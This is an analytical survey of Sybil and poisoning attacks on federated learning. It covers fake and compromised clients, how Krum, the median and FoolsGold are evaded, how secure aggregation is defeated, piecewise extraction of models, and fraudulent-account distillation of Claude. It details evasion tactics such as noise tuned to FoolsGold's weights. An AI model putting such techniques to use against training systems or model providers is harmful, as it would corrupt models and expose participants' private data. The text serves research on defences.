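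These were small networks. An operator with its own test data would also notice such a fall in accuracy, even without knowing which accounts had caused it. Cao and Gong suggest that an attacker could instead choose a backdoored base model, which misbehaves only on inputs with a particular pattern, but they leave that for future work.

In 2025, *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* instead gave the fakes training data. In this hybrid attack, 20 of 50 genuine clients are already malicious and each supplies five fakes, so the attacker holds 120 of 150 accounts. Each malicious client trains a model on its own data with one class relabelled as another, and the attacker averages these models into a target model. The attacker then alters the pixels of correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the shared model towards the target. The fakes train on these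 images normally and send the results.

When the attacker acted during the last 50 rounds and the data was spread very unevenly across clients, the final model assigned the attacker's chosen class to 92 per cent of the targeted images in MNIST, 80 per cent in Fashion-MNIST and 64 per cent in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The experiment did not test robust aggregation, because the server used a weighted average and the attacker had four fifths of the accounts.

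In the experiments, turning more genuine clients malicious improved the attack faster than giving each malicious client more fakes, which the paper attributes to the extra data. That may be right, but each additional malicious client also brought five more fakes and removed an honest participant, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of having more fakes and fewer honest participants.

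### Keeping training from finishing

Training needs a rule for when to stop. The server can fix the number of rounds in advance, or save effort by stopping once the updates become small or the error on test data no longer falls. In a 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues described training inflation, an attack on the second kind of rule.

In one experiment, five Sybils joined ten honest clients in training a digit classifier. Each honest client held a uniform sample of the digits. The model did not converge while the Sybils sent bad updates, so the server kept running training rounds. Every extra round used the honest clients' computing time and bandwidth. An operator would probably notice training that never ends, so the attacker can also choose when to let the model converge, by having the Sybils send tiny updates or gradually lower their own learning rate.

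MultiKrum prevented the attack when its setting $f$ exceeded the number of Sybils, but failed with $f = 2$ and five Sybils. A cap on training rounds would limit the waste more reliably, although the model might still be poor when training reached it.

The excess-noise attack in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* increases the variance of the shared model, so a server that waits for the model to settle would presumably wait longer.

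### Isolating one client's update

A hospital's update can reveal a lot about the records used to compute it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the total of a round's updates. In the original version, by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks make each update look like noise, but they cancel in the total.

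Secure aggregation hides a hospital's update only if the server doesn't know the other updates in the total. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dishonest server can make sure it knows them. For a round with $M$ places, the server selects one target and fills the other $M-1$ places with its own Sybils. If these all send zeros, the total is the target's update, even though the cryptography has worked correctly. The server can also send out a model with parameters that make individual training examples easier to extract from the update.

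The attacker is the operator, so its own checks on new accounts are no protection. It doesn't need many Sybils either, because it also chooses who takes part in each round. It can put one user in a round of 100 with 99 fake devices, even if the system has millions of genuine ones. According to Boenisch and colleagues, Google researchers once added 189 Sybil devices to the live training of the Gboard keyboard for a research project.

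An outsider would find this much harder. If the server honestly picks 25 clients at random and half the pool is fake, the chance that a round contains exactly one honest client is less than one in a million. It rises to about one in five when 90 per cent of the pool is fake.

Some systems add noise as a second layer of protection. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small amount of noise, and the noise in the total is enough to protect everybody. With clipping limit $c$ and noise level $\sigma$, each client's share has variance

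$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{M-1}.$$

In a round of 100 clients, the noise each client adds has a standard deviation about a tenth of what that client would need on its own. If the other 99 clients are Sybils that add no noise, only the target's own noise protects its update. A server can get around secure aggregation without Sybils by sending the other clients a model that makes their updates zero, but those clients would still add their noise.

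Boenisch and colleagues simulated rounds of 50 participants with 20 CIFAR-10 photographs each, varying the number of Sybils to measure how much other honest participants protect a target. With 49 Sybils, the server could extract 87 per cent of the target's photographs individually according to their table, or 95 per cent according to their text. With ten honest participants, including the target, the figure was 40 per cent. It was 13 per cent with thirty and zero with forty. The extracted photographs are noisy, and some are barely recognisable, but the server often gets several copies of the same one and can average them to get a clearer image.

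Shuffling the clients' messages before the server sees them can also hide who sent what. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that this fails in the same way, because a server that knows all the fake messages can pick out the real one. It suggests that clients with secure hardware could prove to one another that they are running the correct protocol. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves without anyone else's help. Adding that much noise makes the model less accurate.

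Replacing the average with a median would not help. The server could have half of its Sybils send very large values and the other half very small ones, so that the median would be the target's own value for every parameter. Secure aggregation can also interfere with defences against poisoning. Fung and colleagues had to assume that FoolsGold's server sees every client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

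### Collecting a model piece by piece

Some projects train large models on volunteers' machines connected over the internet. A model may be too big for one machine, so the network splits it into consecutive blocks of layers, called stages, and gives each machine one stage. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (*Unextractable Protocol Models*, 2026) want such a network to pay its contributors from the model's earnings. This works only if no participant can obtain a full copy of the model.

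An attacker with a few machines will almost never hold all the stages at once. But the attacker can save one stage, leave, rejoin under a new name and hope for a different stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack. Suppose the attacker has a share $p$ of the machines, and the network runs $R$ copies of each of $S$ stages. The chance of holding some copy of a given stage at any one time is about $pR$, and over $T$ time steps it grows to about $pRT$. The chance of having collected every stage is then roughly

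$$(pRT)^S .$$

The approximation holds only while $pRT$ is well below one. For a model with eight stages, $pR = 0.01$ and independent draws, the chance of a complete set is about 3 per cent after 100 steps, 67 per cent after 300 and 95 per cent after 500.

New accounts give an attacker more chances to be assigned to a particular stage, but they don't increase the attacker's share $p$, because every machine in this network has to do real work. The network could require each participant to stay with one stage, but that doesn't stop an attacker who leaves and returns as a new participant. In their 2020 survey of Sybil strategies, Fung and colleagues noted that no known attack on federated learning used accounts that leave and rejoin.

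The proposed defence makes stages from different times incompatible. At regular intervals, neighbouring stages agree on a random invertible matrix. One stage multiplies its outgoing weights by the matrix, and the next multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse. The two cancel, so the model still computes the same function, but a stage saved before the change no longer fits one saved after it. Newcomers also have to wait for two such changes before they get a stage. The chance of collecting a compatible set falls to about $(T-2)(3pR)^S$, or around three in ten billion for the eight-stage example after 500 steps.

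An attacker could still collect stages that don't match and train the assembled model until it works. Long and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and needed at least 60 per cent of the computation that training from scratch would take. They ran everything on a single machine, so nobody knows yet how well the defence works on a real network with real attackers. The defence also assumes that the attacker controls only a small share of the machines. If nobody can extract the model, nobody can inspect it or switch it off, which Long and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

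### Copying a model through customer accounts

When a company sells access to a model, a competitor can send the model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, but they try to stop others from doing so by limiting how much each account can use, closing accounts that behave suspiciously, and refusing customers from certain countries. With enough accounts, an attacker can keep each one within its limits and continue when some are closed.

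Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, including over 13 million to MiniMax, across about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

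A single request might look innocent, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of such requests arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In some cases the accounts also shared payment methods and timing.

Further accusations followed in June. According to TIC's en la Web's *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (2026), a Spanish blog post that relays press reports, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If those figures are right, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, a rate that a busy programmer might well exceed.

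In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and these transcripts are the most valuable material for someone trying to copy the model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. Anthropic also caps usage and bills persistent abusers for blocked queries. It still closes accounts, tens of thousands of them according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

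All these figures come from the company that says it was attacked. Both the February totals and the October reduction would miss any fraudulent accounts that the company has not linked to a campaign. How much the copying helped is also uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on the February accusations, treats the size of the performance benefit as the core question.

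## What does a genuine account add, and which attacker is more realistic?

An attacker who takes over a hospital's account gains an accepted identity, a history and real patient records. The records are most useful against robust aggregation, because the attacker can use them to design a harmful update that resembles an honest one.

A takeover also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Cao and Gong point out that someone who emulates phones on a PC has full control of them, whereas malware on another person's phone has to avoid raising alerts.

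### Hiding among the honest updates

Honest updates differ from one another, so a robust rule has to accept some variation, and an attacker who knows how much it accepts can deviate by that much. Suppose 80 honest clients and 20 compromised ones send updates to a server that uses Krum with $f = 20$. Assume the honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters around a common centre, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $d$ is large. Two honest updates then lie a squared distance of about $2d\sigma^2$ apart. If the attacker's accounts all send the same vector, $z$ standard deviations from the centre in every parameter, that vector's squared distance from an honest update is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$.

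Krum scores each update by its 78 nearest neighbours. For a bad update, 19 of those are identical copies at distance zero, which leaves 59 honest ones. The server therefore adopts the attacker's vector if

$$59\,(1+z^2) < 78 \times 2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad z < 1.28 .$$

An honest update is typically about one standard deviation from the centre in each parameter, so the vector that Krum adopts is hardly further out than usual. But honest errors point in random directions and largely cancel over many rounds, while the attacker chooses the direction of its error. To stay under 1.28, the attacker needs good estimates of the centre and $\sigma$, which it can get by training honestly on real data.

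Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) built attacks on this principle in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, the attacker estimates which way honest training would move each parameter and pushes it the other way as far as the aggregation rule allows. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the honest range. Against Krum, the attacker chooses one harmful vector and has its other accounts send near copies to help it get selected.

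One experiment trained a neural network on the MNIST digits with 100 devices. The attacker controlled 20 of them, and the server was given that number. The table shows the share of test images that the final model got wrong.

| | No attack | Random values | Flipped labels | Optimised, with data from the 20 devices | Optimised, with data from all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
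| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The random values came from the same distribution as the honest ones but had almost no effect, because they had no consistent direction. Flipping labels had little effect against two of the three rules, even though that attacker also had real data. The attack became dangerous when the attacker used the data to design the updates.

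Against Krum, an attacker with data from 20 devices did nearly as well as one with data from all 100. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker with less data caused about half as many extra errors, and only about a quarter as many in a simpler model (logistic regression). These results are consistent with the proofs for the median and the trimmed mean, which bound the error only up to an unspecified constant.

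Fang and colleagues write that the attacker could inject fake devices or compromise real ones, and they treat the two alike from then on. But they assume that the attacker knows the training data on the devices it controls, and a newly created device doesn't have any.

### The same share with and without real data

Mozaffari and colleagues compared the two attackers and hybrids of them. They spread CIFAR-10 unevenly over 1,000 clients and trained for 2,000 rounds, choosing 25 clients at random for each. They also used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in which each of 3,400 writers is one client.

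The fake clients had no data and used MPAF, which pulls the model towards a bad one. The compromised clients used DYN-OPT, an optimised attack. It averages the honest updates the attacker can compute, then moves that average in a harmful direction as far as it can without losing its effect on the aggregation rule. In the hybrid attack, the attacker takes over a few clients, trains an image generator on their pictures and gives its output to many fake clients, which also use DYN-OPT.

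The next table gives the model's accuracy when the attacker holds 20 per cent of all accounts. On CIFAR-10 that means 251 fakes, one compromised client with 249 fakes, or 200 compromised clients. On FEMNIST it means 850 fakes, four compromised clients with 845 fakes, or 680 compromised clients. The trimmed mean and MultiKrum were given the actual number of bad clients in each round.

| | No attack | Fake | Hybrid | Compromised |
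|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 76.05% | 32.78% | 13.29% | 10.61% |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 83.66% | 32.49% | 20.61% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 83.44% | 79.89% | 24.71% | 23.07% |
| CIFAR-10, norm clipping at 0.5 | 78.86% | 27.55% | 22.05% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10, norm clipping at 2.0 | 83.68% | 15.48% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| FEMNIST, median | 84.29% | 78.48% | 73.61% | 69.93% |
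| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 87.52% | 78.04% | 72.09% | 68.13% |
| FEMNIST, MultiKrum | 87.45% | 86.58% | 75.88% | 69.39% |
| FEMNIST, norm clipping at 0.5 | 86.35% | 80.33% | 79.59% | 74.47% |
| FEMNIST, norm clipping at 2.0 | 87.49% | 79.95% | 78.99% | 73.28% |

Random guessing gets 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the compromised clients reduced the model to roughly chance under every rule except MultiKrum, where accuracy was 23 per cent. Fakes did less damage in every row. On CIFAR-10 under the median, the hybrid attack came close to the full takeover (13.29 against 10.61 per cent), and the difference is smaller than the hybrid's variation between runs, about 6 points. All these figures are the best accuracy in any round of training, so the final model may have been worse.

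The hybrid's success is surprising given how little data it had. On CIFAR-10, the single compromised client had no images from three of the ten classes and only one image of an aeroplane, which the generator more or less memorised.

MultiKrum showed the largest gap between accounts with and without data. With 20 per cent bad accounts, a typical round has five of them among 25 clients, so MultiKrum scores each update by its distance from the 18 nearest others. Only four of those can be fakes when the update is itself a fake, so the score must include at least 14 honest updates, which are far from the fake's enormous one. Norm clipping, by contrast, is vulnerable to fakes late in training. Honest updates shrink below the clipping limit, but each fake still sends an update of the maximum length, so the fakes gain influence as the model converges.

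### How much of the difference comes from the data

The experiment changed two things at once, because the accounts without data used MPAF and the accounts with data used DYN-OPT. Mozaffari and colleagues report one comparison that partly separates them. They took over five CIFAR-10 clients and copied the pictures to 106 fakes without generating new ones, for a 10 per cent share. Under the median, accuracy fell only to 65.09 per cent, whereas fakes with no data had cut it to 49.04 per cent at the same share, and fakes with generated pictures to 33.48 per cent.

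So fake clients that had real pictures and used DYN-OPT did less harm than fake clients that had no pictures and used MPAF. The same was true under the trimmed mean and norm clipping, but not under MultiKrum. Mozaffari and colleagues attribute DYN-OPT's weak result to the copied data, which made the reference updates too similar for it to find an effective attack. If they are right, the attack needs varied honest updates, which a handful of real clients can supply only with the help of a generator.

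Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, showed that accounts without data could do far more damage than they had with MPAF. They argue that earlier attacks were weaker because their updates from different rounds cancel each other out. In tests on MNIST with the trimmed mean, late in training, over 35 per cent of the parameters in MPAF's malicious updates were pushed in the opposite direction from the round before. For the attack of Fang and colleagues, the figure was over 40 per cent. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks one random direction at the start and pushes the model that way throughout training. If the shared model isn't moving in that direction, the attacker infers that the defence is filtering out its updates and sends smaller ones.

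In the experiments, the attacker added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, and so held 17 per cent of the accounts. For comparison, the older optimised attacks were given the updates of every honest client. The table shows error rates.

| | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack, all honest updates known | MPAF, no data | PoisonedFL, no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 2% | 6% | 11% | 89% |
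| MNIST, MultiKrum | 2% | 6% | 3% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 35% | 44% | 35% | 90% |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 8% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

MultiKrum had looked almost immune to fakes without data, but this attack reduced its CIFAR-10 model to random guessing. The exception is the last row, where the attack with full knowledge did more damage on the Purchase shopping records. Xie and colleagues write that wherever PoisonedFL did not do more damage than a rival attack, both had reduced the model to random guessing. That isn't true of this row, where random guessing would be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

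A compromised account can always ignore its data and behave like a fake one, so compromised accounts are at least as strong as an equal share of fakes. The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that having real data often adds little once the attacker without data uses a good method. A compromised account also has an accepted identity, which matters a great deal if the operator keeps new accounts out.

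### How many accounts an attacker could plausibly hold

In experiments, attackers often control 20 per cent of clients, but many researchers doubt that this happens in practice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that attack papers had assumed that up to 25 per cent of clients were compromised, and defence papers up to 50 per cent. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to compromise about 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

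They put the practical limit at about 0.01 per cent of clients for an attacker who controls the software on each device and can send any update, and at 0.1 per cent for one who can only change the data on the device. They base these limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on a count of hijacked clients in a live system. They also test 1 per cent, which they call impractically high.

At those shares, the attacks they tried did little. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by no more than a point at the practical limits, and in most settings by less than a point even with 1 per cent of clients compromised. When they ran one attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients compromised, accuracy was unaffected under MultiKrum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping.

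They also found that even the plain average usually withstands attack, although a single bad client can set it to any value. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled the updates from 0.01 per cent of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent. For FEMNIST, they give the loss as ten points in their introduction but about two in their results. They attribute the average's robustness to random client selection. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised client, and training on honest clients' updates then repairs the damage.

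That protection depends on small rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that production systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, and they acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this kind of attack on the plain average. With 5,000 clients per round and the same 0.01 per cent compromised, 39 per cent of rounds would include at least one compromised client.

Cao and Gong object that security concerns the worst case. If the server picks a compromised client near the end of training, the model may not have time to recover. With 50 clients per round, the chance of this happening in the last ten rounds is about 5 per cent. The two papers also measure accuracy differently. Shejwalkar and colleagues record the best accuracy in any round, which an operator gets by testing every version of the model and keeping the best, while Cao and Gong record the accuracy of the final model.

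They accept that an attacker can compromise only a tiny share of a large system, such as 0.01 per cent, but their main objection is that an attacker can afford a large share of fake accounts by emulating phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had excluded fake accounts by assumption, think an operator whose system lets in millions of them should fix that before deploying federated learning at all.

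The two sides therefore agree about takeovers but disagree about whether fakes can enrol, which neither side tested. Cao and Gong ran simulations and did not try to enrol emulated phones in a live service.

Mozaffari and colleagues think each side describes a different kind of deployment. They expect less than 1 per cent of clients to be compromised in systems such as Gboard and Siri, and more than 10 per cent to be fake where an application runs on an insecure platform or learns from social-media accounts. Connected cameras and routers fall in between and suit the hybrid attack. This division seems sensible, but their evidence for the first group is thin. They say attackers can't inject many fake clients into Gboard or Siri and cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose threat model assumes protection against Sybils.

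On that division, a comparison at equal shares is also slightly unrealistic, because the attacker's realistic choice is between a few compromised accounts and many fake ones. At 1 per cent of clients, compromised accounts usually reduce a robust rule's accuracy by less than a point. At 10 per cent, fakes using MPAF reduce the median's accuracy by 27 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.5 on FEMNIST, and they reduce MultiKrum's by 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The fakes' greater number can easily outweigh their lack of data.

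These percentages don't fit small consortia. In a group of ten hospitals, an attacker who takes over just one controls 10 per cent of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would control a member's software for long, since such organisations maintain their systems professionally and have signed contracts. An attack is also less likely because a hospital that attacked its partners would be in breach of contract, and an outsider who hacked one would risk prosecution.

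### What the accounts cost

Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost of their attacks by imagining a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, whose owner sells control of each device for $1. They assume that 1 per cent of the devices already run the target application and hold real data. A buyer therefore has to pay for about 100 devices to get one compromised client, but can create a fake client by installing the application on any device.

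On these assumptions, controlling 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 system costs $20,000 with compromised clients and $251 with fakes. A hybrid attack with one compromised client costs $250, because the devices bought while searching for that client can serve as fakes.

It is fairer to compare the cost of attacks that do equal damage. Under the median, 100 compromised clients reduced accuracy to 33.10 per cent, 251 fakes to 32.78 per cent, and a hybrid of one compromised client and 110 fakes to 33.53 per cent. The table shows what each attack would cost under different assumptions.

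| Assumption | 251 fakes | Hybrid, 1 + 110 | 100 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a device, application on 1% of them | $251 | $111 | $10,000 |
| Application on 0.1% | $251 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Application on 40% | $251 | $111 | $250 |
| Application on every device | $251 | $111 | $100 |
| Application on 1%, fakes emulated at 1 cent each | $2.51 | about $100 | $10,000 |
| Application on 1%, each new registration costs $100 extra | $25,351 | $11,111 | $10,000 |

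Takeovers become cheaper than fakes if the application is on more than about 40 per cent of the hijacked devices, and cheaper than the hybrid if it is on more than about 90 per cent. Shares this high could occur if the botnet consists of one model of camera and the application comes preinstalled. The hybrid loses its advantage over fakes if the application is very rare or emulation is nearly free.

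An operator has more control over the cost of registering. If each new account costs the attacker about $39 more, fakes are no cheaper than takeovers. For the hybrid, the break-even figure is about $90. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical device costs about $25. If every fake needed its own device, 251 fakes would require $6,275 worth of devices, which is still less than $10,000. They list buying phones as one way to build a network of compromised clients, though accounts on such phones are Sybils.

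These break-even points apply to median aggregation on CIFAR-10, where 251 fakes did as much damage as 100 compromised clients. Under MultiKrum, 429 fakes using MPAF did less damage than 50 compromised clients, so fakes would have to be much cheaper to break even. With an attack as effective as PoisonedFL, they might not have to be so cheap.

The price of an attack also grows with the number of genuine clients. Holding 20 per cent of the accounts takes 250 fakes for every 1,000 genuine clients, so in a system of Gboard's size it takes 250 million, or $250 million at a dollar each. Even 1 per cent would cost about $10 million. Much of the disagreement about what share an attacker could realistically hold probably arises because the same share that costs a few hundred dollars against a thousand clients may be unaffordable against a billion.

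The model also leaves out labour. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the application changes. They add that a team with such access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or through advertising fraud. An attacker using fakes would also have to keep up with changes to the application. The difference between $111 and $251 is negligible compared with an engineer's salary.

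### Research since 2024

Several later papers still assume that a large share of clients is malicious. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests an attack on 50 clients, with 5 to 20 per cent of them malicious. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests a defence that uses a separate model to evaluate each update. It reports accuracy above 98 per cent with up to 35 per cent of clients malicious, in systems of 50 to 150 clients.

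*XFED* (2026) comes closer to the scale of a real service. It describes an attack in which the malicious clients do not collude, and some of its tests have 10,000 clients, with 1 per cent taking part in each round. Against SignGuard, a robust aggregation rule, the attack's measured impact was 22 with 5 per cent malicious clients and 73 with 20 per cent, which left the model nearly unusable. At the prices Mozaffari and colleagues assume, taking over 5 per cent of 10,000 clients, or 500, would cost $50,000, while adding enough fakes to make up 5 per cent of the total would cost $526.

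*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats a criticism that Shejwalkar and colleagues made five years earlier. It argues that studies may misrepresent how effective attacks are when they fix the number of compromised clients or assume an unrealistically high percentage of them.

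## Can fake accounts be recognised by what they send?

MultiKrum can mistake Sybils for honest clients because the Sybils' updates are so similar to each other. In 2018 Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence that instead gives less weight to accounts whose updates are too much alike. Its premise is that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do, since each honest client has its own data.

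FoolsGold works well against any number of clones. It doesn't stop a single corrupted account, and fakes can evade it by making their updates differ from one another. If fakes are as numerous as honest clients and imitate them well enough, no rule can distinguish the two from their updates alone.

### How FoolsGold sets the weights

The server first adds up everything that client $i$ has sent so far:

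$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}.$$

Clients train on small random batches, so even two clones send somewhat different updates in a single round. Over many rounds the random differences partly cancel, and the common direction remains.

The server then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of clients:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two totals point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It does not depend on their lengths, which is useful because a Sybil can change the length of its update at will, but changing the direction weakens the attack. The server can also restrict the comparison to the parameters that most affect the model's predictions, or give those parameters more weight.

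An honest hospital may resemble the fakes, especially if it treats the patients they target. The server corrects for this with a step called pardoning. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. Wherever $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$, the similarity between clients $i$ and $j$, by $v_i/v_j$. This reduces the similarity counted against client $i$ when it resembles a more suspicious client.

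Finally, the server turns similarity into a weight. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, divides all the $\alpha_i$ by the largest of them so that at least one client keeps full weight, and computes

$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right),$$

raising negative results to 0 and lowering those above 1 to 1. It multiplies each client's update by its weight and adds the results to the model. With the setting $\kappa = 1$, which Fung and colleagues used, a client whose highest similarity is above about 0.62 gets no weight, and one below about 0.38 gets full weight, provided that some other client resembles nobody.

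Suppose two fakes have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.7 to one real hospital, while another hospital resembles no other participant. Pardoning reduces the first hospital's similarity to $0.7 \times 0.7/0.98 = 0.5$, which gives it a weight of one half instead of the zero it would get without pardoning. The fakes have $\alpha = 0.02$ and get a weight of zero either way.

The logarithm matters when there are many fakes. If the server used $\alpha$ as the weight, each fake would have a weight of 0.02, and 990 of them would count for as much as 20 hospitals. In an experiment without the logarithm, 990 Sybils succeeded.

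Pardoning doesn't help two honest hospitals that resemble each other, since neither is more suspicious than the other. If their similarity is 0.7, both are given zero weight.

### The original tests

Fung and colleagues trained classifiers on the MNIST digits, photographs of ten people's faces, records of network traffic, and Amazon reviews. They used between 10 and 50 honest clients, and in the standard set-up only one of these clients held examples of each class. The attackers relabelled examples of one class as another.

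In the largest test, 990 Sybils joined ten honest clients and tried to make the model read 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept accuracy high. It also withstood five separate groups of five Sybils attacking different classes at once. When five Sybils tried to make the model read one digit as another, for every possible pair of digits, the most successful attack caused it to misread 2 per cent of the targeted images. MultiKrum failed once more than about a third of clients were Sybils. FoolsGold also works without being given the number of Sybils.

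The main tests used only the similarity of updates within one round, without the history or the filter for important parameters. A separate experiment used five Sybils that trained on one image at a time, which makes updates vary a great deal. In that experiment, the attack succeeded when the defence ignored the history but failed when the defence used it.

Honest clients are unusually easy to tell apart when each has its own class, so Fung and colleagues also varied how far clients' data overlapped, up to the point where every honest client held a uniform sample of all classes. In every combination they tested, the attack changed the label of fewer than 1 per cent of targeted images. They attribute this to random batches, which keep honest clients' updates different even when their data is alike.

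That explanation is hard to reconcile with the use of history. If adding up updates brings out the direction that clones share, it should also bring out the direction that similar honest clients share. The low attack rate doesn't show that the server kept its honest clients, since the rate could also be low if the server wrongly discarded most of them along with the Sybils. Hospitals with similar patients, such as those on which Tertulino and colleagues later tested FoolsGold, are therefore a harder case than one client per digit.

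### An attacker with one account

FoolsGold did worst in the tests with one malicious client, because a lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble. Fung and colleagues say that such a client is indistinguishable from an honest one. In the network-traffic test with one attacker, the server wrongly treated an honest client as colluding with the attacker and reduced the honest client's weight. In another test, a single client failed to plant a backdoor in the digit classifier, but accuracy fell below 80 per cent because the model had trouble recognising 7s.

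Besides mislabelling data, a lone attacker with full weight could send an update large enough to overwhelm the rest, because FoolsGold does not limit an update's magnitude. Fung and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the operator already has a defence against oversized updates.

To stop lone attackers as well as Sybils, the FoolsGold paper combines FoolsGold with MultiKrum, set to expect one bad client. In the test, five Sybils attacked the digit classifier while a sixth client sent the vector leading straight to the poisoned model. Each defence failed on its own, but the combination stopped both attacks.

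The combination still depends on knowing how many independent attackers to expect. If someone takes over three of the ten hospitals and uses each to attack a different class, the three updates may have little in common, and a server configured for one outlier could miss two of them. Captured accounts that all relabel the same class would be easier to catch, because even Sybils whose data was 90 per cent honest sent recognisably similar updates in the tests.

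### Fakes that add noise

Suppose every fake wants to send the same vector $v$. Instead of $v$, fake $i$ sends $v + n_i$, where $n_i$ is random noise $s$ times as long as $v$. In a model with many parameters, independent random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to $v$. The inner product of two fakes' updates is then about $\lVert v\rVert^2$, and each update has squared length of about $(1+s^2)\lVert v\rVert^2$, so their similarity is about

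$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}.$$

If the fakes draw new noise every round, the noise partly cancels in their histories, and their similarity rises to about $1/(1+s^2/T)$ after $T$ rounds. The table gives the resulting weights under FoolsGold with $\kappa = 1$, assuming that some honest client resembles no other client.

| Noise relative to the shared vector, $s$ | Similarity after one round | Weight | Similarity after ten rounds of fresh noise | Weight |
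|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

A fake account can defeat the history by sending the same noise every round. Its similarity to the others then stays at the one-round value however long training lasts.

The noise does little to disrupt the attack, because it partly cancels when the server adds up the updates. With $m$ fakes of equal weight, the shared part of their total grows in proportion to $m$, but the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. If 100 fakes each add noise twice as long as $v$, the total noise is only a fifth as long as the shared part. Extra accounts therefore help the attacker hide and make the attack more precise.

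Honest clients with similar data can look more suspicious than the fakes. Suppose the ten hospitals' updates also consist of a common part and individual differences, and the differences are half as long as the common part. By the same formula, the similarity between the hospitals' updates is 0.8. If the fakes use $s = 2$, their similarity is 0.2, and FoolsGold gives the fakes full weight and the hospitals none. Using the history of updates makes this worse, because it increases the similarity between the hospitals.

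Fung and colleagues tested a version in which two Sybils send $v + n$ and $v - n$, so that the noise cancels exactly in the sum. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters, but the attack rate fell almost to zero when it compared only the parameters that most influence the output, fewer than 10 per cent of the total. At 1 per cent, accuracy began to suffer because honest clients also seemed to be colluding.

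The filter removes noise from parameters that don't matter to the model, such as those for the black background of a digit. But if both fakes have the same weight, $n$ and $-n$ cancel in every parameter, so an attacker who knows about the filter could put the noise in the parameters it keeps. The experiment seems to have tested only noise that the filter could remove.

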